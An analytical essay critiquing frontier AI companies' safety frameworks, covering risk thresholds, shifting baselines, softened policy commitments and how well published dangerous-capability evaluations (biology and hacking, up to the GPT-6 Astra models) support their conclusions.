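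The word "confidence" in the MIRI authors' title is stronger than their evidence supports. A company might omit a probability because its staff have no idea what it is. Still, someone at the company has to decide that the risk is acceptable before releasing a model. Campos and colleagues make the related point that developers implicitly set a risk tolerance when they choose their safeguards. The MIRI authors do show that outsiders could not examine the decision to accept the risk. They also believe that superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster, but a reader can reject that view and still want the missing probabilities.

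Collman and colleagues criticised a version of OpenAI's safety policy that the company replaced the same month. The new version treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, as they wanted, and its safeguards reports should include an assessment of the remaining risk. It still gives no probability of harm that the company would accept. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, also partly address the criticism.

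### Measuring the wrong thing precisely

A precise threshold is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, analysed the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company inferred it from test results and other evidence and sorted its models into safety levels. Kasirzadeh applied two standards from the social sciences to this process: validity, or whether the levels track the actual risk, and reliability, or whether different assessors would assign the same level. A threshold can be reliable without being valid if, for example, everyone agrees that a model scored 61 per cent on a test that reveals little about real attacks.

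Anthropic's earlier policy defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objected that the company had not justified these figures, and warned that a developer could argue for a higher number of deaths to escape stricter rules. The definition also left out indirect harms, and harms from several models that were each below the threshold but dangerous in combination. Anthropic has replaced that policy, but OpenAI uses figures of the same size to define severe harm and also does not explain why it chose them.

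Kasirzadeh also objects to the tests, arguing that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output, depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every way of using a model. Until better methods exist, Kasirzadeh suggests setting the higher thresholds more cautiously and placing the burden of proof on the developer. More precise wording would not be enough, because a developer could satisfy a very precise threshold without measuring the danger.

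Safeguard targets have the same problem. A rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed can still let a persistent user through. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A useful target would also have to cover how quickly the company detects and blocks such users.

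Capability is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, and often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is. For example, the risk from an unchanged model could rise because more criminals learn to use it. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring such changes.

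Estimating the risk directly would avoid some of these problems, but critics could object that the estimates are falsely precise. That objection is stronger for dangers with less historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cases such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, which happen often enough to supply useful data. Catastrophic biological attacks are much rarer, and there is no historical baseline for AI systems escaping human control. A single figure for that risk would imply more knowledge than anyone has. A wide range, with the reasons for it, would be more honest and still give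 critics something to examine.

### Thresholds that move with competitors

Some companies judge a model partly by what other developers have already released. There are good reasons to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. People commit cyberattacks without AI, so it would make no sense to blame a model for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore usually favors measuring the increase in risk for dangers that already exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, it adds little risk. However, the same paper notes that most evaluations do not systematically make this comparison.

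The difficulty is that the baseline can move. Suppose the threshold is ten points, as in the earlier example, and a developer releases a model that raises novices' success rate by eight points. A competitor compares its own model with that one, finds another eight-point rise and also stays below the threshold. After four such releases, the success rate has risen by 32 points, although no model has crossed the threshold. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would have crossed it, with a total rise of 16 points.

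*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a possible "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing. The problem could get worse if each company assumes that the others will be reckless, because each can then treat its own recklessness as adding little risk.

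Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Read literally, this means that once another available model enables a scenario, a new Meta model could be just as dangerous as that one without ever crossing the threshold.

OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against a fixed 2021 baseline. A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

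These conditions limit the decline but do not prevent it. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, since attackers could already use the competitor's model. However, two companies that both followed this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because neither could go below the other's level, and the least careful developer would set the minimum for the rest.

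Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a serious concern about what a company should have to do after its model crosses a threshold, but a much weaker reason for moving the threshold itself. A company could keep a fixed baseline, announce that its model had crossed it, and then argue separately that stricter safeguards would achieve little while a competitor offered the same capability without them. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge a significant overall risk, however small its own share, partly follows this approach.

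## Do developers say in advance what would change their minds?

Medical researchers usually register a trial before they run it. They state the main outcome they will measure, how many patients they will recruit and how they will analyse the data. Without such a record, a company whose drug failed to prevent heart attacks could call the trial a success because the drug lowered blood pressure, and readers would not know that blood pressure was an afterthought. Researchers can still change their plans after registering, but everyone can see when they do.

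Tests of AI models also need criteria set in advance. Suppose a model is dangerous, and its developer runs five tests, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of giving a reassuring result. If the developer names the deciding test beforehand, it will wrongly clear the model 20 per cent of the time. If it chooses after seeing the results, it will have at least one reassuring test to choose from 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Real tests tend to give wrong results together, which would narrow the gap. Still, a developer that sets its criterion after seeing the result can nearly always find one that the model meets. This need not involve dishonesty, because staff who already believe that a model is safe will find the reassuring tests more convincing.

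A full precommitment covers both the test (which score leads to which conclusion) and the policy (which conclusion leads to which action).

### Which score would count

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the most direct complaint about the tests, which is that companies rarely named a score that would have changed their conclusion. It covers reports on models such as OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make biological weapons, but didn't say what result would show that they had reached that point. For hacking, it relied on its models' failure to do well enough on professional-level challenges, but didn't say what score would have been high enough.

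Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities. AI Lab Watch could not tell whether the company believed that the model was weaker than human experts or that it would be safe even if it were stronger. A score above the experts' would disprove only the first belief.

Anthropic disclosed more. It mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, though it mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. It did explain its reasoning for one set of hacking challenges. A model without the skills they require would be unlikely to help attackers much, so failure would count as evidence of safety. But Anthropic described success as only a minimum requirement for being useful in an attack, so readers could not tell what it would conclude if the model succeeded.

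Some developers set criteria but do not publish them, as with OpenAI's indicative thresholds. Google DeepMind has similar "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may soon reach a dangerous level. The staff who set an unpublished criterion can hold themselves to it, but it is of little use to outsiders, who do not know the figure and cannot see whether it changes.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws. The framework commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. That is close to what AI Lab Watch wants, although OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish those conditions.

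AI Lab Watch thinks it should be easy for companies to say what would change their minds, and harder for them to improve their testing or accept outside accountability. A company would find it easier to publish a threshold than to defend it, because nobody knows how a test score translates into help with a real weapon. But a company that already uses a threshold internally could publish it along with its doubts.

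### The LAB-Bench episode

Even a published threshold can stop being informative from one report to the next. Anthropic used a version of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, to help judge whether its models needed ASL-3 protections. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic called this test "saturated" for that purpose and wrote that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

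A few months later, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again in its report on the Claude 4 models. This time it wrote only that the models were below the threshold. According to a footnote by AI Lab Watch, Anthropic did not repeat its earlier judgement or mention having made it.

Anthropic may have changed its mind about the test for good reasons, or included the result for completeness and given it no weight. But someone who read only the later report would have taken "below the threshold" as evidence of safety, even though the company had dismissed that kind of evidence a few months earlier.

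The episode probably made little practical difference for Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two new models, because Anthropic launched it with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic had warned when it released Sonnet 3.7 that coming models might need them. The episode matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic decided did not need those protections. AI Lab Watch could not tell which tests that decision depended on, so LAB-Bench may have had a large effect on it or none.

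### Which finding would compel which action

A developer could name in advance every score that would change its mind without committing to what it would do next. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what OpenAI's April 2025 policy obliges anyone to do. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. In the theory's terms, a dashboard warning light "requests" that the driver fasten a seat belt, while a car that will not start without the belt "demands" it.

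The researchers sorted the policy's provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They did this for each of the three main decision-makers: the chief executive or a designee, an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. People can work around every type of provision except those that demand or refuse an action. The researchers also compared the policy's coverage with a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that the policy gave priority to evaluating only three of the catalogue's 24 categories.

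Coggins and colleagues found nothing in the policy that requires a safeguard, or even an evaluation. The advisory group recommends safeguards for models at the High and Critical levels, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations or decide without it. The board may reverse a decision but does not have to, so they count this too as a request. They conclude that the policy does not guarantee any mitigation.

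That conclusion follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues reason that the policy is physically a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however firm its wording, so the result does not show that OpenAI's policy is weaker than other developers' policies. Some of their labels are also debatable. OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its policy because they did not affect its decisions. Coggins and colleagues classify this as encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities, but "allowing" would fit better.

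Their most important finding, which does not depend on the labels, is that OpenAI's policy explicitly lets the chief executive make decisions without the advisory group. An internal expert judgement that a model needs safeguards therefore does not bind the company.

But a guarantee is a very high standard, and trial registration would not meet it either. A more useful test is whether an outsider could tell if the company had broken its word. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards does fairly well, because people could at least find out whether development had stopped. Its promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk does badly, because no particular outcome would count as breaking it.

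Much of the wording in other policies has the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies describe decisions to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI, for example, says it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

A developer can also specify which findings would require action but leave the action to be decided later. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. The company launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without publicly defining ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The 2025 policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, and Anthropic had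 tested Opus 4 for them, but the company had not specified the safeguards that would follow.

Google DeepMind says openly in its current policy that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches the relevant level. This is sensible engineering, since a safeguard designed two years early might be useless. But the company would then be choosing safeguards when a finished model is ready for release and delay is most expensive.

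### Commitments that became softer

Two companies revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, xAI between February and August 2025 and Google DeepMind between February and September. The study compares the old and new wording.

| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | "May" give vetted outside testers unredacted publications |
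| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for accelerating AI research | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

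Google DeepMind's removal of the "2x" makes its threshold much harder for outsiders to check. The figure was only an example, but it gave critics something to hold the company to. If AI progress doubled in speed, Google DeepMind could now argue that this was not "substantial", or choose a different historical period for comparison. Anthropic, by contrast, has since put a doubling into its own threshold.

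Stelling and colleagues caution that a company making such revisions might be tightening its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or dropping a commitment that had turned out to be badly designed. Softer wording can also be more accurate. In its first policy, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. AI Lab Watch found that OpenAI had ignored this promise before weakening it in the 2025 version, and called the new wording "more honest".

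Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made its framework stricter in some ways and looser in another. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company began to track some risks earlier and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The previous version gave two illustrative levels of a model's ability to evade human oversight. The new version tracks the lower level, with periodic risk assessments, but no longer lists the higher one.

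The "2x" did not return, and updates to safety cases remain optional. Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. There can be good reasons to do this, since an alert that triggers too early is not very useful. But the provision lets the company change a criterion after seeing the result, and the policy does not require it to publish the old and new figures.

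### Changes shortly before a release

A revision looks most suspicious when a new model is about to come out. OpenAI published the second version of its policy on 15 April 2025, just before releasing o3. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions.

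In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called this a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but concluded that it made no functional difference, because both versions let OpenAI release a highly capable model once safeguards had reduced the risk. Mowshowitz thought the biology thresholds had improved, but that the most serious threshold for AI research had become much harder to reach. A model could previously meet it by independently finding a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Under the new version, it would have to be a superhuman researcher or speed up progress fivefold for months.

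The timing alone does not show that OpenAI changed its policy to allow o3's release. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High level, so the old rules would probably have allowed the release too.

Anthropic's revision the following month is harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required it to stop employees with access to systems that process a model's weights from stealing those weights. Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard. If it didn't, Anthropic complied on launch day only because of the revision.

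### Tests that wear out

Developers can reasonably object to demands for fixed criteria. Models improve so fast that a difficult test can become useless within months, as Anthropic said of LAB-Bench. OpenAI reported that one of its biology tests was "reaching saturation" with o3. A company that had tied its decisions to such a test would have a criterion that no longer distinguished between models.

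But a saturated test still provides some information. If models used to fail it and now pass, they have gained an ability whose absence the developer once counted as evidence of safety. The developer could announce in advance that once a model scores above a certain level, it will stop using the test to rule out danger and will treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied safeguards to models because they could not rule out danger, so this approach can work in at least some cases. The drawback is that harmless models will sometimes get safeguards they don't need, which is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter on biology questions but much less so when it is a halt to development.

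Medical researchers also sometimes need to change their plans, and they can amend a registered trial. An amendment is most trustworthy if the researchers made it before they saw the outcome and recorded the date and the reason. AI developers have more trouble making changes before they know the outcome, because they test unfinished versions of a model during development and may have a good idea of the final result long before the official evaluation. An honest amendment would therefore have to state which results the staff had already seen.

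### What change logs could settle

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs explaining their policy revisions, so that outsiders can tell whether a revision reflects learning or a weakening of commitments. They cite Anthropic's early 2026 policy rewrite as evidence that this is feasible, because the company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

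Other companies have done less. The "Past Updates and Changes" section of Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy lists only the dates of two earlier versions. OpenAI's 2025 policy has an appendix that describes changes, but Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete. A marked-up copy of the old text would avoid that problem, and Anthropic has published one for its most recent revision.

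In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish any material changes to that document, with justifications, within 30 days. The promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Even for changes the promise covers, OpenAI could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and give its reasons four weeks later.

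Developers should be able to accept change logs, since they could still revise anything. Critics would gain less, because a company can always give a respectable reason for a change it made under commercial pressure. But a log would at least make it easy to see if a series of revisions all loosened the rules shortly before a release.

A log of policy changes would also have omitted the LAB-Bench episode, because that happened in the reports on individual models. To record it, Anthropic would have needed a running list of its tests, with the threshold for each, what a score above or below it would mean, and the date Anthropic stopped relying on the test. Most of the companies that AI Lab Watch criticised could not yet fill in such a list from what they have published, because they have not said how they would interpret the scores.

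## Do the published results show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities?

A test result shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a dangerous model would have scored higher. AI Lab Watch looked for arguments to that effect in the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025, and mostly did not find them. Many of the models had scored well, but the companies usually still concluded that the models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported this. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the reports are more useful as examples of reasoning than as evidence about current risks.

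### High scores in biology

OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that o3 was close to its High threshold for biology but had not reached it. It published results from four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one test that OpenAI thought it was nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. AI Lab Watch thought these results, if anything, pointed towards a dangerous capability. OpenAI may still have been right, because a model can outscore experts on written questions and be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, but OpenAI did not make that argument or any other for its conclusion.

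One of the four results also understated o3's improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, tests whether models can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. On it, o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1, so anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that OpenAI's version may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

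Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but the only results it published were scores on six multiple-choice tests, which it compared with those of older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The VCT comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version than Gemini did. Still, comparing Gemini with experts gives a very different impression from comparing it with older Gemini models, and Google DeepMind did not explain why a model at that level would be safe.

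Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published more results than the other two companies, and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison would be reassuring if Opus 4 had only just reached the danger level, but if Opus 4 was well past it, Sonnet 4 could have been past it too. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4, so readers could not tell how much safety the difference between the models provided.

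### Hacking tests without an interpretation

OpenAI gave two reasons for believing that its models could not hack dangerously well. The models had limited success at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they could not complete realistic simulated attacks unless testers gave them code containing the solution.

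AI Lab Watch objected that Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, had solved 70 per cent of the professional challenges without using the internet. The danger level, which OpenAI had not stated, must therefore have been higher than that. OpenAI's other reason was stronger, because a model that needs the solution to carry out a simulated attack probably cannot carry out a real one alone, though it might still help a skilled person.

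Anthropic described two kinds of test as key indicators of catastrophic risk from hacking. On a set of four network challenges, Opus 4 solved the easy one and one of the three medium ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The other kind used three cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model attacks. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done very well. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but it didn't publish the cyber range scores or explain why they were low enough.

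AI Lab Watch was less critical of Google DeepMind's hacking results. It accepted that the models' scores were low enough to suggest safety and objected only that the company had not published its thresholds. Low scores can therefore satisfy even a severe critic, but AI Lab Watch also believed that poor elicitation had made many of the companies' scores too low, which would weaken this kind of evidence too.

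### What the biology tests measure

Even with a clear threshold, a developer would have to show that its test measures something relevant to real weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined this question for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They found no published biological risk tests from four of the eight developers they looked at (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), so the companies that AI Lab Watch criticised were among the more open ones.

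Sets of questions with automatically graded answers made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the VCT the most informative of the common ones because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find online. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on VCT questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench, which Anthropic had called saturated, less relevant. Part of it asks models to spot errors that the test's writers had inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. Models had largely saturated both LAB-Bench and the Proxy by mid-2025.

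Ho and Berg thought that a low score on such tests was a good sign of low risk, while a high score was ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, that every dangerous model gets a high score on a certain test, and that 60 per cent of harmless models do too. A model with a low score must then be harmless, while a model with a high score has about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.54)). A high score therefore doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it removes the developer's main reason for saying that the model is harmless.

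The test is ambiguous because a person who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. Some skills come only from practice. Real projects also need equipment, materials and repeated experiments, and a group may struggle to secretly obtain a suitable laboratory. Written questions hardly test whether someone could overcome these obstacles.

Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons rely heavily on this gap. Ho and Berg found their objections reasonable but not decisive. Virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Some practical knowledge can also be put into words, and models were doing well on tests of it. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon, but that nobody could rule it out. They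 therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4.

Trials with human participants test more directly whether a model is dangerous, but Anthropic's report on one of them was hard to interpret. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only internet access scored 25 per cent. Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that score, which would be 125 per cent. AI Lab Watch called the threshold absurd. It could make sense if scores can exceed 100 per cent, but Anthropic did not state the range.

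The trial also involved written work rather than laboratory work. Ho and Berg favoured physical trials, perhaps every six months, but warned that these could mislead too. A trial could exaggerate the danger if the task were too simple or the organisers provided equipment that an attacker would have to find. It could understate the danger because participants in a short study may be less persistent than someone who wants a weapon.

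### What the reports left out

AI Lab Watch picked out the problems it considered important. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for checking reports on chemical and biological tests more systematically. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: relevance to a threat, construction of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison scores and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the total is 23 if each set of alternatives counts once.

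In October 2025, Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them judged each criterion separately, then settled their disagreements with the third's help. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 of those were met fully. No report met the other 7.

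No single report came close to 16 on any one test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, best-reported test | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

The companies could have closed part of this gap by adopting one another's reporting practices. For example, Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its VCT scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores. The seven criteria that no company met included an example question from the test, a full description of elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues therefore confirmed AI Lab Watch's main complaint, at least for biology and chemistry.

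McCaslin and colleagues published their standard after all three reports had come out, so the companies could not have followed it. The standard also covers only question-based tests, not red-teaming or human trials, which may have been the more important evidence for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. And it measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet all the criteria with a useless test.

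The omissions extended beyond biology. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on how much context they provided. The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Twelve reports mentioned their assumptions, but none did so comprehensively. Such assumptions include how a test relates to real-world outcomes, which the companies' arguments left out.

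### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have good reasons to leave out some details. A report that listed exactly which steps in building a weapon a model can help with would be useful to people who want to build one. Publishing test questions can also make a test unreliable for later models, which may learn the answers during training.

Ho and Berg accepted that this explained only part of the secrecy. The range of possible scores on Anthropic's trial would not help a terrorist, and neither would the names of the red-teamers. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies publish a single example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. A company could also show the full details to an independent reviewer, who would publicly confirm that the tests were sound. STREAM gives credit for this, so a company does not have to publish hazardous information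 to score well.

The developers also argue, as Anthropic did for some of its hacking challenges, that a model without a prerequisite skill cannot do the harder task. This argument is sound if the skill is necessary and the model actually lacks it. It also explains why developers use quizzes that look nothing like the work a terrorist would do. But developers can only use the argument while models fail these tests, and models began to pass them over the following year.

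### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

With Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic stopped claiming to have ruled out dangerous capabilities in biology, writing that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI's claims about hacking changed later. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days.

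OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached that level, based on evidence much closer to the feared ability than a quiz score would have been. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser and supervised it only for safety and validation. Astra had the browser's source code and could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain greater privileges within 12 hours.

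OpenAI was also careful with a result that suggested dangerous capabilities. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score overstated Astra's ability because the model had seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

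Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. It reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in one of its test suites, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest group, called Elite. OpenAI wrote in its system card that Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical threshold's reference to "many" hardened systems, since OpenAI's own experts had described only two successes.

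A model can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later produced evidence more relevant to that condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and also rated it Critical. That model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

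The test also had limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with alert defenders might have stopped the attack. Even so, together with the browser and operating system results, this is good evidence for the Critical rating. If that rating is wrong, it would lead to unnecessary safeguards, which is less serious than the missing safeguards that would follow from a mistaken rule-out.

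None of this proves that the companies were wrong about their models in 2025, since Astra is much more capable than o3 or Deep Research. AISI's results also give some support to one of OpenAI's more recent judgements, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical, failed every attempt on the same network. A rule-out claim can be correct even if the published argument for it is poor, but outsiders in 2025 had no way to tell whether the companies' claims were correct.

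### Whether the explanations have improved

OpenAI's newer system cards contain much more of the missing reasoning, especially for biology. The GPT-6 Astra card gives a numerical "indicative threshold" for each of the four tests that OpenAI used to assess the High level. Three of the thresholds are roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

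| Test | Threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score if refusals count as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The last column counts every refusal as a success, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions and a model may refuse a question it could answer. This gives an upper limit on the score and puts Astra above the threshold on three tests instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, but said that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion.

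Readers can now compare each score with a stated standard, which they could not do with the o3 report. But OpenAI does not explain how the four results combine. Passing three of the four tests was enough for the High level, and it is unclear whether passing two would have been. This could soon matter, because OpenAI thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed. Reed and colleagues had asked for an indication in advance of which combination of results would signal a higher risk, though not for a binding rule.

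OpenAI still claims to rule out the Critical level in biology, which a model reaches if it can help experts develop new threats or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI used four tests in which models predict the results of biological experiments, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one test, the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein, and a perfect score is 1. Astra scored 0.40, below the published threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In another argument from prerequisites, OpenAI says that this task is easier than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that a model lacks Critical capabilities.

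OpenAI's argument is better than the ones AI Lab Watch criticised, but a model that is bad at biological design could still help an expert who is good at it, for instance with laboratory work or planning. OpenAI lists both among the main obstacles it wants to monitor, but the four tests concern design. The company also calls its thresholds preliminary and admits they were difficult to set.

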